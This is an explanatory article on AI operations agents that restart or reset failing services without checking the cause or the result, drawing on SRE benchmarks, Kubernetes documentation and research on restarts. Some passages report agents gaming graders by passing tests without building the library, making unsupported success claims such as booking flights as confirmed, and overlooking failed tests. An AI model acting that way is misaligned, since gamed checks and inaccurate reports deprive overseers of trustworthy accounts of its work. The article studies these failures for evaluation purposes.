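# Cargo-cult behaviour in AI agents: restarts and resets used as fixes without validation

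## Agents that operate software, and where the term "cargo cult" comes from

Cargo-cult behaviour in AI agents is the habit of applying a standard remedy to a broken computer system, most often a restart, without checking whether it suits the problem or whether it worked. An agent here is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that repeatedly calls tools and reads their results until it ends the loop itself. Companies now use such agents to keep online services running, where a wrong guess can prolong an outage or destroy data. No known study measures the habit directly, so any judgement about restarts has to rely on related measurements, such as whether an agent repairs the right component.

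### What an agent does when a service fails

Site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running, began at Google more than twenty years ago. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent that Google now runs on its own systems. The agent starts work when it receives an alert, an automatic message that some measurement has crossed a limit. It runs several investigations in parallel and tests hypotheses about the cause, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents. It then picks a mitigation, an action that should stop the harm, and waits for a set period. If the alert clears, the loop ends. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again and picks a different mitigation. When it can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its permitted limits, it hands the incident and its notes to a human engineer.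 A person must approve the action first for critical operations, but the agent acts alone in minor incidents. *AI in SRE* reports that the agent has run across thousands of incidents.

Outside a company like Google, test environments show most clearly what such an agent can see and do. *SREGym*, by Clark, Su and colleagues, presents a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of 90 failures in live systems, which an agent must diagnose and repair. The agent can query metrics (numbers recorded over time, such as memory use or error rate). It can also search logs (text that programs write as they run) and traces (records of a single request's path from one program to the next). It can use a command line to inspect and change the system.

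At the end, the agent submits a written diagnosis, which a second language model grades against a checklist of nine questions. It also submits a notice that the repair is finished, which triggers a test of the system itself. Separating the two checks is useful because an agent can write a confident account of a repair while the service is still failing.

The systems in this benchmark run on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many machines. In Kubernetes, a service is a program, or several copies of one, that answers requests over a network. A container is a running program packed with everything it needs, so that it behaves the same wherever it runs, according to Kubernetes' documentation. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes deploys and consists of one or more containers that share storage and a network address, according to Kubernetes' *Pods*.

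### Faults, symptoms and four common remedies

In software, a fault is the underlying cause of a problem, such as a bug or a wrong setting, and a symptom is any observable effect of it, such as errors, delays or alerts. Painting over a ceiling stain hides the symptom for a while, but the fault, a leaking pipe above it, remains. Clark and colleagues use an older, more detailed vocabulary, in which a fault causes abnormal behaviour inside the system (an error), which may spread until users notice it (a failure). For someone trying to repair the system, errors and failures are both symptoms.

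The distinction affects how one can test an agent. Clark and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for using tools that produce symptoms without an underlying fault. The only way to end these symptoms is to switch off the tool, so the agent has nothing to repair. Their own benchmark plants faults and adds some harmless disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a pod that crashes and comes back. The agent sees symptoms from both and has to work out which ones matter.

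Four remedies turn up again and again in this work, and people often mix up their names. A misbehaving phone supplies an example of each:

- A **restart** stops a program and starts it again with the same code, settings and stored data. This is switching a frozen phone off and on; the photos are still there afterwards.
- A **reset** returns a system to an earlier or empty state and discards stored data, settings or work. Wiping the phone to its factory condition is a reset, and the photos go.
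- A **retry** issues the same operation again after it failed, like redialling when a call doesn't connect.
- A **rollback** goes back to the previous version of the code or settings, like reinstalling last month's version of an app because the new one crashes.

The distinctions are less clear on real systems. According to Kubernetes' documentation, data in an attached storage volume survives a container restart, but a program that kept its only copy of something in working memory loses it, so a restart does some of the damage of a reset. The documentation also warns against confusing a container restart with a pod restart. A pod is the environment around a running program, and it lasts until someone or something deletes it. Kubernetes then typically builds a replacement from a stored template, which can include environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts.

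A rollback can also do harm. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes go live in quick succession, returning to the last working version may remove bug fixes and security patches released since.

### A cart service with three possible faults

Suppose an online shop's cart service, which tracks what each customer intends to buy, starts returning errors. An alert goes off and an agent takes on the problem. The errors have one of three causes.

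The process, or running program, may have hung because two of its parts are each waiting for the other to finish. It is still running but can make no progress. A restart cures this because the new process begins without the stalled wait. Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* describes a small regular check that detects such a state and automatically triggers a restart, which can make an application more available "despite bugs". The restart clears the condition that stopped the service, but the flaw that allowed the program to hang is still in the code. A fault that depends on a passing condition, and does not return when the program starts afresh, is a transient fault.

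Or the program may have a slow memory leak. It allocates a little memory for each request and doesn't release all of it, until it slows down or exceeds its limit and the operating system kills it. A restart frees the memory and stops the errors, but the program starts leaking again, so the problem returns minutes or weeks later, depending on how fast the memory fills.

The third possibility is a missing setting. For example, the cart service might need to get prices from another service but lack the setting that holds that service's address. A restart doesn't fix this, because every new copy of the program starts without the setting. This is a persistent fault, meaning one that survives a restart.

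The three may look the same on a graph of the error rate when the alert goes off. Just after a restart, the hung process and the leak still look the same because the errors have stopped in both cases. A loop that ends as soon as the alert clears would rightly close the case of the hung process, but it would also close the case of the leak, which the restart hasn't fixed.

One problem in *SREGym* closely resembles the missing setting. The shop's front end, which receives customers' requests, lacks the address of the cart service. Clark and colleagues show how two agents handled it. Stratus, an agent designed for SRE work and running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, first listed the pods and found them all running with no sign of a crash. It then changed a suspiciously low memory limit on the product catalogue, which was one of the planted distractions. It never checked the cart's address, and the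 shop stayed broken. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4, began with the traces of cart requests, which showed calls failing while the pods looked healthy. It then inspected the front end's environment variables, found the address missing and restored it, and the services recovered.

This single pair of runs illustrates a mistake but can't establish how common it is. Stratus looked at the system before acting, and its mistake was settling on the first oddity it found, not restarting something. The list of healthy pods is still relevant to restarts, because an agent that takes "running" to mean "working" will accept the same list as proof that a restart succeeded, even though the list looked no different while the shop was down.

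Putting the address back also restarts the program, because Kubernetes applies a changed template by creating new pods to replace the old ones. The restart is necessary because the program receives these settings at startup. Someone who saw only that the pods had restarted and the shop had recovered could easily credit the restart. The next time a setting went missing, that person would restart the pods without restoring the setting, and the problem would remain.

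### From Melanesia to programming

People usually use "cargo cult" to mean crediting the visible part of a procedure with the effect of a part that nobody saw, but the history behind the phrase is rather different.

The original movements arose in Melanesia, the islands of the southwest Pacific that include New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, mostly under colonial rule. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) describes a typical movement, in which a prophet with messages from the spirits persuaded a community that social harmony and ritual, such as dancing, marching and raising flags, would bring cargo. Cargo could mean tinned food, tools and money, but it could also stand for respect, salvation or freedom from colonial government. The term "cargo cult" first appeared in print in November 1945, in a letter to the colonial magazine *Pacific Islands Monthly*. The letter's writer was worried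 about unrest among local people and meant the term as an insult. Anthropologists adopted it soon afterwards.

The physicist Richard Feynman gave "cargo cult" the sense that most people now know. *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), his graduation address at the California Institute of Technology, describes islanders who had seen wartime aircraft land with goods and wanted it to happen again. They laid out runways, lit fires along the sides and sat a man in a hut with wooden headphones on his head. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no aeroplanes land. He applied the name to research that follows the outward procedure of science but lacks something he considered essential, care not to fool yourself. An honest experimenter reports anything that might make the result invalid, including other possible causes and how the experiment ruled them out. Much the same standard applies to repairs.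 If errors stop after a restart, the restart may have stopped them, or a brief network disturbance may have ended at the same time.

Programmers took the phrase from Feynman and changed its meaning. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines *cargo cult programming* as "ritual inclusion of code or program structures that serve no real purpose". The programmer will usually explain the extra code as protection against a past bug, though nobody ever fully understood the bug or why the code seemed to prevent it. The blog post *cargo cults* (2006) quotes the programmer Eric Lippert, who says cargo cult programmers know what a piece of code does but not how it does it, so they make random changes and test each one until something works. An agent that restarts a service and closes the case skips the testing that these programmers do.

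Anthropologists have largely given up the term. Lindstrom reports several objections: "cargo" meant more than manufactured goods, "cult" insults people's sincere beliefs, and the combined label groups movements that may have little in common. Some were political movements against colonial rule, and the label makes them look foolish. A few scholars still defend the term as useful for comparison.

The popular story also has factual problems. Shirriff (2025), in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor*, found from older reports that the movements began well before the Second World War, with accounts dating back to 1919, and that believers expected ships far more often than aircraft. Shirriff suspects that the bamboo control towers come from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 Italian documentary with scenes that were probably staged. A Los Angeles cinema showed it two months before Feynman's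 speech. Feynman's description closely resembles the film, though Shirriff concedes that nothing proves he saw it. Software engineers still repeat the wartime version. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retold it in a July 2026 conference address as an example of mistaking ritual for cause.

Shirriff mentions a case in a footnote that fits the popular story badly but suits the subject of restarts rather well. In 1966 the Miyanmin people of New Guinea cleared an airstrip in the forest with hand tools. A patrol found it usable, and missionaries then landed there every month with medicine and goods for a store. From a distance, this working airstrip would have looked like the runways in Feynman's story.

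Shirriff also notes that the two technical senses contradict each other, because Feynman's cargo-cult science cannot work, while cargo-cult code does work without anyone understanding it. A blind restart of the cart service can fit either sense. If the process has hung, the service recovers and the agent doesn't know why. If the setting is missing, the errors continue after the restart. A restart is therefore cargo-cult, whether or not it works, if the agent chooses it by habit, would have chosen it whatever the system's state, and counts it as a fix without checking. Used this way, the phrase describes a pattern of action and implies nothing about Melanesian people or about what, if anything, an agent believes.

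## When a restart is the right repair

Restarting a broken program is often the right thing to do, even before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Engineers have had evidence since the 1980s that many software faults disappear when a program is restarted, and they have built very reliable systems by relying on this. A restart can therefore be a sound choice for an agent too, under conditions that are fairly clear from the supporting research.

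### Faults that disappear on a second attempt

The classic argument comes from Gray (1985), *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*. Jim Gray worked for Tandem Computers, which made machines that keep running when a part fails. He guessed that several thousand bugs remained in Tandem's four million lines of code, yet customers' systems typically ran for years between failures.

Gray argued that most faults in established software are transient. Testing catches the bugs that cause a failure every time, which he called Bohrbugs because they are solid, like the Bohr model of the atom. The bugs that testing misses appear only under a rare coincidence, such as two operations running in an unlucky order or storage filling up at the wrong moment. Gray called these Heisenbugs because they tend to vanish when someone looks for them. If the program returns to a clean state and repeats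 the operation, the coincidence probably won't recur.

Gray checked this against the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. The spooler ran as pairs of processes. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found one among 132 software faults. He also cited a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running 76% of the time.

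The figure of 131 in 132 is a poor guide to how often a restart will fix an online service. It comes from a single program, and Gray described it as the only experiment he had done on the question. His reasoning applies to software that has been through design reviews, several rounds of testing and months or years of use, whereas a cart service may receive new code several times a day. He also counted wrong settings under system administration, not software, so the cart service's missing setting would not have been among the 132. System administration, which also includes mistakes by operators and maintenance staff, caused 42% of the system failures he analysed, after he excluded early faults in new products and failures of unduplicated discs.

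### Programs designed for restarting

How safe a restart is depends on the program's design. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed building internet services that stop only by crashing and start only by running their recovery procedure. They argued that every program needs recovery code because crashes will happen, and that this code is more likely to work in an emergency if it runs at every start. Crashing and recovering can also be quicker than an orderly restart. In their informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart after an orderly shutdown and 48 seconds after a crash, with no important data lost.

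The design requires a program to keep all important data in a separate store, such as a database, because a restart wipes the program's working memory. Every call between parts needs a time limit, so that nothing waits forever for a part that is restarting. Each request must also be marked as safe or unsafe to repeat. Viewing a cart is safe to repeat, but charging a card isn't, unless the system records the charges it has already made.

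A year later, in *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues rebuilt an online auction site so that they could restart one small component, which they called a microreboot, while the rest kept running. They then planted faults while 500 simulated customers used the site. Restarting the whole process took about 19 seconds and caused an average of 3,917 requests to fail, while a microreboot took less than a second and caused an average of 78 to fail.

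The researchers tried 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data. For 19 of them, the site needed at most a microreboot to start serving customers again. The other seven needed a larger restart, a repair of the database or other measures. The researchers found no published survey of faults in such systems and chose theirs on the advice of engineers, so these results don't give a success rate for real failures.

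A restart could also get the site serving customers again while leaving its data wrong. Some faults wrote plausible but wrong values, such as one user's identity in place of another's. After the restart the site answered requests normally, but someone still had to repair the database by hand. Because errors such as an altered bid amount produce no error message, the researchers detected them by also sending each request to a healthy copy of the site and comparing the answers.

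These experiments are probably the best argument for restarting first and diagnosing later. In one test, 102 requests failed during the first second of waiting, more than would have failed during an entire microreboot. The researchers calculated that a system could perform 49 useless microreboots for every useful one and still do no worse than a single correctly targeted restart of the whole process.

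The same measurements support diagnosing first when a restart is disruptive. A microreboot that began 53 seconds late still did less damage than a full restart that began at once. An agent that can restart a single component can therefore spend most of a minute finding the right one and still do less damage than an agent that restarts everything immediately.

### Software ageing and planned restarts

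Some programs need restarts even when nothing has failed yet. Software ageing is the gradual decline of a long-running program that uses up memory, network connections or other resources without releasing them, as in the leaking cart service. A planned restart frees the resources before they run out. Candea and Kawamoto's team reported that some of the largest American financial companies restarted their Java servers every day for this reason.

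The team added two memory leaks to the auction site and wrote a service that monitored free memory. When less than about 35% of memory was free, the service restarted components one after another until more than 80% was free. It recorded how much memory each restart released so that next time it could begin with the component that had leaked most. Over half an hour, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the team restarted the whole process instead.

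This kind of restart replaces a crash at an unpredictable time with a smaller interruption at a chosen one, but it doesn't fix the leak. That may be a good arrangement if the people in charge know the leak exists. It also has little in common with a cargo-cult restart, because a measurement triggered it and another measurement showed what it had achieved.

### How engineers end real incidents

Two studies show what ends serious incidents in Microsoft's services. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined 152 of them in the Teams messaging service, and Satarin presented its figures in a 2023 talk of the same name. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sorted incidents in Microsoft's AI services in much the same way.

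| What ended the incident | Teams | Generative-AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Change to infrastructure | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Action by an outside party | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Corrected settings | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Corrected code | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Passed without a specific fix | 7.9% | 19.7% |

Restarts count as infrastructure changes, along with measures such as adding servers. For the AI services, restarting or rebuilding a component ended 3.1% of incidents. The Teams figures don't include a separate share for restarts.

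Both samples leave out most of the occasions when a restart would work, so the low figure of 3.1% doesn't tell us how often restarts succeed. The samples contain only severe incidents with detailed written reports, and Microsoft has automatic tools that end some problems before customers notice. A hung process that Kubernetes detects and restarts within a minute is unlikely to produce such a report. The figure does suggest that the easy problems have often been fixed by the time an incident is serious enough for someone to call in an engineer or an agent.

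The last row of the table shows that nearly a fifth of the AI services' incidents ended because the service recovered through its own safeguards or the abnormal readings stopped. A restart during one of those incidents would have appeared to fix it.

Rollback did better, especially against faulty settings. In the Teams study, it ended 47% of the incidents caused by configuration bugs, while correcting the setting ended 21%. Many of these bugs came from recent changes, and undoing a change removes the fault along with the symptom, whereas a restart leaves a bad setting in place.

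### Restoring service before finding the cause

In the Teams study, almost four in five incidents ended without a correction to code or settings. Engineers routinely restore service first and find the bug afterwards. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) defend this order in *STRATUS*, which presents the SRE agent that later changed the wrong memory limit in the cart example. They argue that operators can restore service before anyone has found the root cause. Operators can move programs off a faulty machine without knowing which part is broken. They can also reboot a faulty program or reverse its latest changes.

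The argument for restoring service before diagnosing the fault is sound, and users don't care whether the diagnosis comes before or after. An agent can therefore act without a full diagnosis, but it still has to look at the problem first. Moving programs, rebooting and reversing a change fix different problems, so before choosing one, the agent has to know at least whether the trouble is limited to one machine or one program, or began with a recent change.

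It also leaves open how anyone knows that service has returned. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, counts a response as complete only once the responders have verified that the mitigation worked. Later diagnosis also requires preserving evidence of the failure. In Gray's account of a typical 1980s outage, the operator spends about five minutes saving a copy of the system's state before restarting it.

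Some remedies also help with diagnosis. In one incident in *Failures and Fixes*, responders later wished they had rolled back a change, because doing so would have ended the problem and revealed something about its cause. A restart can also be informative if whoever orders it pays attention to the result.

### The cart service in numbers

The cart service is an example of how much a restart can reveal about the cause of a fault. Suppose, from past experience, that there is a 50% chance of a hung process, a 20% chance of a memory leak and a 30% chance of a missing setting. A restart clears the errors in 95% of hangs, clears them at least temporarily in every leak, and never clears them when a setting is missing. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

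In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such incidents, 500 are hangs, 200 are leaks and 300 are missing settings. Restarting once clears the errors in 475 of the hangs and all 200 leaks, so it appears to work in 675 incidents. A restart is therefore a reasonable first step when nothing else is known.

In the other 325 incidents the errors continue. Of these, 25 are hangs and 300 are missing settings, so the chance that the process has hung is now about 8%. A second restart would clear 95% of the hangs, or 23.75 on average, which would resolve only 7% of the 325 incidents. The remaining 1.25 hangs would be among 301.25 unsolved incidents, so the chance of a hang would fall to about 0.4%.

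| Cause | Before any restart | After one failed restart | After two failed restarts | After the errors clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hung process | 50% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 70.4% |
| Memory leak | 20% | 0% | 0% | 29.6% |
| Missing setting | 30% | 92.3% | 99.6% | 0% |

The calculation for a second failed restart assumes that restarts are independent, so a hang that survived the first still has a 95% chance of being cleared by the second. Real hangs may not behave like that. Candea and Kawamoto's team describe a component that locks a database through a connection it shares with another component. Restarting the first component doesn't release the lock, and restarting it again straight away won't either. If all 25 stubborn hangs are of this kind, a second restart has no chance of working, and the chance of a hang stays at 8% after it fails. Either way, one failed restart is a strong reason to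 look elsewhere.

A restart that stops the errors leaves more doubt than one that fails. Of the 675 incidents in which the errors stopped, 200 are leaks, so there is a 30% chance that the problem will return. Waiting to see whether the errors come back reduces this doubt. If nine in ten leaks would bring the errors back within a day, then after a day without errors, 20 of the 495 remaining incidents would be leaks, or about 4%.

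Reading the settings before the restart would help even more. An agent that finds the price service's address in place can rule out the 300 incidents with a missing setting, and a restart clears the errors in 675 of the remaining 700, or 96%. If the address is missing, the agent knows what to restore and can skip the speculative restart.

### What a restart costs

A restart usually has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out, such as the loss of evidence. While the cart service hangs, its memory still shows which two parts are waiting for each other. A restart erases that record, and with it the best chance of correcting the code. Saving the memory first takes time during an outage. If the service runs as several copies, an agent may be able to take one hung copy out of use and keep it for examination while it restarts the others.

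Customers lose work as well. Any request in progress fails, and in the microreboot experiments some requests failed even after the full restart had finished, because the server had lost its record of who was logged in. A restart also usually empties the program's cache, a fast temporary store of recently used data, so the program runs slowly and sends extra queries to its database until the cache refills.

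During a restart, other machines have to handle the load. When Candea and Kawamoto's team doubled the usual number of users and restarted the process on one server of a pair, 3,227 requests took longer than eight seconds, a common limit on how long customers will wait. In a group of eight servers, only nine requests took that long, because the other seven could share the work. Gray noted that work also piles up during an outage, so the load just after a restart is the heaviest the system ever has to handle.

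In modern services, the disturbance from a restart also spreads along chains of calls. Bindschaedler (2026) points out in *Rebooting Microreboot* that restarting one service makes its callers' requests fail or stall, and that the callers then retry, which amplifies the failure. In records from Alibaba, one restart typically affects eight services.

### When retries keep a system overloaded

Retries can prolong a restart or, worse, lead to a metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the trigger has gone because its own reaction to the overload sustains the overload.

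Suppose that the cart service can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers normally send 600. If the shop's front end gets no answer within a second, it sends the request again, up to two more times. A network fault then blocks the replies for a few seconds. Every request times out, and the load climbs to three times 600, or 1,800 a second. When the network recovers, the cart service is still receiving more requests than it can handle, so they wait in a queue for longer than a second. By the time an answer is ready, the request has timed out and the front end has sent it again. The service runs at full capacity but almost nobody gets a cart, even though the network fault is over and there is no recent mistake in the code or settings.

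A restart might end this, because it empties the queue. It might also fail for a reason unrelated to the original fault. If the service comes back with an empty cache and can handle only 500 requests a second at first, the 600 new ones are already too many, and the retries build up again.

The reliable way out is to reduce the load until the service catches up. Candea and Fox warned in 2003 that repeated requests can overload a recovering component and make it fail again. They suggested limiting the number of retries and varying the waiting time between callers so that the retries don't all arrive together. Their prototype held new requests back at the entrance while components restarted. An agent that examines only the cart service will find a busy process and a long queue, which it could mistake for a hang. Comparing the number of requests that reach the service with the number that customers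 are sending would reveal the retries. Another restart would interrupt any requests that were still getting through, and the front end would send those again too.

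## What makes a restart cargo-cult behaviour

The same restart command can be a sound repair in one incident and a cargo-cult restart in another. What separates them is the rest of the agent's log, the record of its tool calls, their results and the messages it wrote. A restart is cargo-cult behaviour if three conditions hold together:

- The agent did not choose the restart on evidence about the system's state.
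- No plausible reading of that state would have changed the choice.
- The agent concluded that the restart had worked because it had carried it out.

The same conditions apply to a reset or a retry. The evidence below comes from related tasks such as refunds, coding and diagnosis, not from restarts.

### Evidence before the restart

An action can be correct and still rest on nothing. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. It may pick the right charge, enter the right amount and receive a successful response without ever checking that the charge was a duplicate. They call an action supported only if the agent had established every fact it requires beforehand:

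Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

Here *a* is the action and R(a) is the set of facts it requires. Each fact must be about the right object, so reading the amount of one charge doesn't establish the amount of another, even if the two happen to match.

For the cart service, the list R(restart) might contain two facts: the cart process is the part that is failing, and it has the settings it needs. The alert establishes neither, because it shows only that errors have risen. A log line from the product catalogue wouldn't establish them either. The list can be short because the agent needs only enough evidence to prefer a restart to the other remedies.

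Lin and colleagues use the task, the tool results and the order of events to judge whether an action was supported. They don't inspect the model's reasoning, so their method shows what information the agent had when it acted, but not whether that information influenced the choice.

### Whether another reading would have changed the choice

*MicroRemed* (2025), a benchmark for repairing online services, treats choosing a remedy as a function that takes the suspected cause, the faulty component and the current state of the system, and returns a set of actions. In a cargo-cult restart, the agent would choose to restart whatever state the system was in.

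A reading is plausible if the agent's tools could realistically have returned it when that alert went off. For the cart service, it might be a list of settings without the price service's address, or a request count three times the number customers are sending. An agent meets the condition if it would restart the service whichever of these readings it got.

A single log can rarely prove that an agent's checks had no effect on its decision to restart, though it can come close. If the agent requested the settings and ordered the restart in the same step, the settings can't have affected the decision. Otherwise someone has to compare logs from incidents with the same alert but different causes, or rerun the incident with a different reading, to see whether the agent still restarts.

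*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a suitable experiment, designed to test whether recovery steps help an agent. It keeps the system the same and varies only whether the agent sees current information, outdated information or nothing. To test a restart, one could show an agent the cart's settings with the address present in half the runs and missing in the other half. If the agent restarts the service equally often in both halves, the settings it saw did not affect its decision to restart.

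Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three agents on 43 tasks. Making one decisive record unavailable reduced the share of runs in which an agent acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in about half of the runs. Altering a record so that it ruled the action out, which was possible in 22 tasks, reduced the share by 55 to 70 points. These agents responded to what they read, and more to contrary evidence than to missing evidence.

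Some agents trust readings too much. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted web search results and found that agents adopted the false information 68% of the time. So researchers should test whether a particular agent ignores readings when it chooses to restart, rather than assume that agents in general do.

Restarting without first checking the system's state can also be reasonable. If every likely cause calls for a restart, the check isn't worth waiting for. The same is true if the component restarts in under a second and the restart disturbs almost nobody. In these cases, the restart isn't cargo-cult behaviour as long as the agent checks afterwards whether it worked.

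### Four levels of success

"The restart worked" can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the last. The table applies them to the three possible faults in the cart service, assuming the restart clears the hang.

| After one restart | Hung process | Memory leak | Missing setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command returned without error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The component reports itself healthy | Yes | Yes | Often yes |
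| Users' requests succeed | Yes | Yes | No |
| They still succeed after the time in which the fault would return | Yes | No | No |

A command that returns without error shows only that the system accepted the instruction. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin et al., 2026) warns that an agent's claim that it has finished must not replace the record of what was executed. Even that record can't show that the restart restored the service, for example that an online shop is taking orders again.

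A component's own health report is better, but it covers only what the health check tests. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes software for running agents across several machines. In that software, a remote machine could register successfully and appear online while requests forwarded to it failed, because registration and requests used different routes. Likewise, the pods in *SREGym*'s broken shop showed as healthy while the cart did not work.

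The agent has to make a request itself to find out whether users' requests succeed. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions for a checking agent, which must use the same command, page or screen as a real user. Because "Loading != functioning", it must also click or submit something and see the state change. For the cart service, that means adding an item and reading the cart back. The agent must also check that the data is correct, since some restarts in the microreboot experiments left a site that responded normally but with wrong data.

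How long the last level takes depends on the fault. Suppose the cart service leaks one kilobyte per request and has two gigabytes of spare memory after a restart. It can handle two million requests before it runs out, which takes about 56 minutes at the usual 600 requests a second but more than nine hours at the nighttime rate of 60. An agent that restarts the service at midnight and tests it at six in the morning will find that everything works. By then the leak has used about 1.3 of the two gigabytes, so checking memory use would reveal the problem hours before customers notice it.

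*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule to score agents that look after a live system while faults keep arriving. A repair earns credit only if the symptom disappears and stays away until the experimenters remove the fault. In the paper's worked example, an agent restarts a service, which recovers and then fails again, so the agent gets no credit. The faults last only four to twelve minutes, however, so restarting a service with a memory leak would still earn credit if the leak took an hour to fill the memory.

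A fault may still be present even if it has not recurred. *Linglong Agent Service* treats non-recurrence as observational evidence, because it depends partly on how much the program has been used. The cart process, for example, may hang again months after a successful restart. A validated repair, the last level in the table, therefore means that the service is working again and has kept working, which is usually what an operator needs to know first.

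An agent infers success from having acted if it closes the case as soon as the command returns, or if it relies on a health report that would have looked the same after a failed restart. An agent that tests real requests but closes the leak case too early makes a different mistake, because it checked the result but not for long enough.

### Repeated restarts

The evidence of cargo-cult behaviour is stronger when an agent repeats a failed restart without learning anything new in between. The agent has ignored what the first failure showed about the cause. In the cart example, a single failed restart already makes a hang unlikely.

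*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found a comparable pattern with broken search tools. Even after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents tested stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. According to the paper, one useless result is weak evidence, since a reworded query may succeed or the source may recover. A second restart can likewise make sense if something has changed, for instance if a database the service depends on has come back.

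A single restart can be cargo-cult behaviour, and the purest cases involve only one. An agent that restarts the cart service, sees the command succeed and closes the incident has no reason to try again, because it never finds out that the restart didn't fix the problem. A definition that required repeated restarts would exclude this agent.

### Behaviour that looks similar

A justified first restart may look identical to a cargo-cult one until the command returns. An agent that knows half of such incidents are hangs can restart before investigating, provided it then tests customers' requests and changes course if they fail. The second step in its log will therefore depend on the test result.

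An agent that reports a restart as a stopgap hasn't counted it as a fix. For example, it might restart the service with the leak and write that memory will run out again in about an hour and that somebody needs to fix the code. The same applies to an agent that couldn't test the result and says so. The checking instructions in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* require the word "unverified" and a reason whenever a decisive check can't run.

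Sometimes the agent is following a runbook, so someone else chose the action. Tian and colleagues built a simple program that works this way, without a language model, to compare with the agents. It looks up each alert in a fixed table. It responds to high error rates with a rollback and restarts a container that the system killed for using too much memory. A restart is also its default for any alert the table doesn't mention. The program acts once and marks the incident resolved if the action succeeded.

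For the leaking cart service, that procedure would be to restart the program and close the case. An agent that followed it would produce a log that is hard to distinguish from the log of a cargo-cult restart, but the missing check is a fault in the runbook, and retraining the agent wouldn't fix it. If the runbook requires a test purchase and the agent skips it, the agent is at fault.

Gaming a grader means passing a task's test without doing the task. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents had to build a software library. Agents that could run the grading test while they worked got near-perfect scores. They did this by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, while the library was unused or missing. Agents without access to the test built real but incomplete libraries.

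Gaming a check differs from a cargo-cult restart in that it depends on what the check measures. For example, a grader might look at an alert five minutes after an agent restarts a service. If the grader instead starts testing purchases the next day, an agent that was gaming the check will change its method, while one that restarts by habit will keep restarting. A log from before the change may not show whether the agent was gaming the check or restarting by habit.

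A false report is not necessarily deceptive. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights through a web page. It clicked, waited and said it could see the reservation details, though it had taken no snapshot of the page. It then entered both flights in a real calendar as confirmed. Nothing in the log supported the agent's claim, but making an unsupported claim is quite different from reading a failure and reporting a success.

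An agent whose report contradicts the log may not have meant to deceive. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes coding agents that overlooked failed tests and submitted their work anyway, and attributes this to overconfidence or misread feedback. Showing deception would require evidence that the agent registered the failure and misreported it. A restart is cargo-cult behaviour if the agent didn't check whether it fixed the problem, so classifying it doesn't require that evidence.

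### Hard cases

#### An unchecked restart that happens to work

This is still a cargo-cult restart even though the customers have their carts back, because none of the conditions depends on the outcome. If an agent restarted the service and closed the case in all 1,000 hypothetical incidents from the previous section, it would be right in the 475 hangs that the restart cleared and wrong in the other 525 incidents. Its reports would be the same in both groups.

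Other fields have similar cases. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 successful coding-agent runs as "Lucky Passes", which reached a working result through blind retries, missing verification or disordered work. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in customer-service tasks that ended correctly, a standard agent had skipped a required reading before 25% of its successful changes in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks.

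Agents can also diagnose a fault correctly by luck. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), an agent correctly reported that a service's settings didn't match the labels on its pods, although it had never looked up the labels. These figures show that counting successes alone would hide the behaviour, but none of them is a rate of cargo-cult restarts. The Lucky Pass label, for instance, comes from a score that partly measures how closely a run resembles other successful runs, so an unusual but careful run could lose points.

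#### An agent that reads the logs and ignores them

A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had looked would miss this case, because a query in the log is poor evidence that the answer affected what the agent did. In the experiment with unavailable records, agents acted anyway in 66 runs, and 65 of those runs included a call to the tool that should have supplied the record.

A restart is cargo-cult behaviour if the agent would have done it whatever its checks had shown. By that standard, misreading a log is not cargo-cult behaviour. *Cloud-OpsBench* describes agents that tested a connection on the wrong port, got a genuine failure and based a wrong diagnosis on it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) describes others that stuck to an early suspicion because they didn't investigate far enough to rule it out. Both groups went wrong by following evidence, and better evidence might have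 corrected them. It won't help an agent that restarts the cart service whether or not the address is missing from the settings it has just read.

#### An agent that runs checks as a ritual

Checks can also become part of the ritual. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei et al., 2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks and found that they checked 99.5% of their completed solutions. The checks caught only 61% of the wrong ones, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

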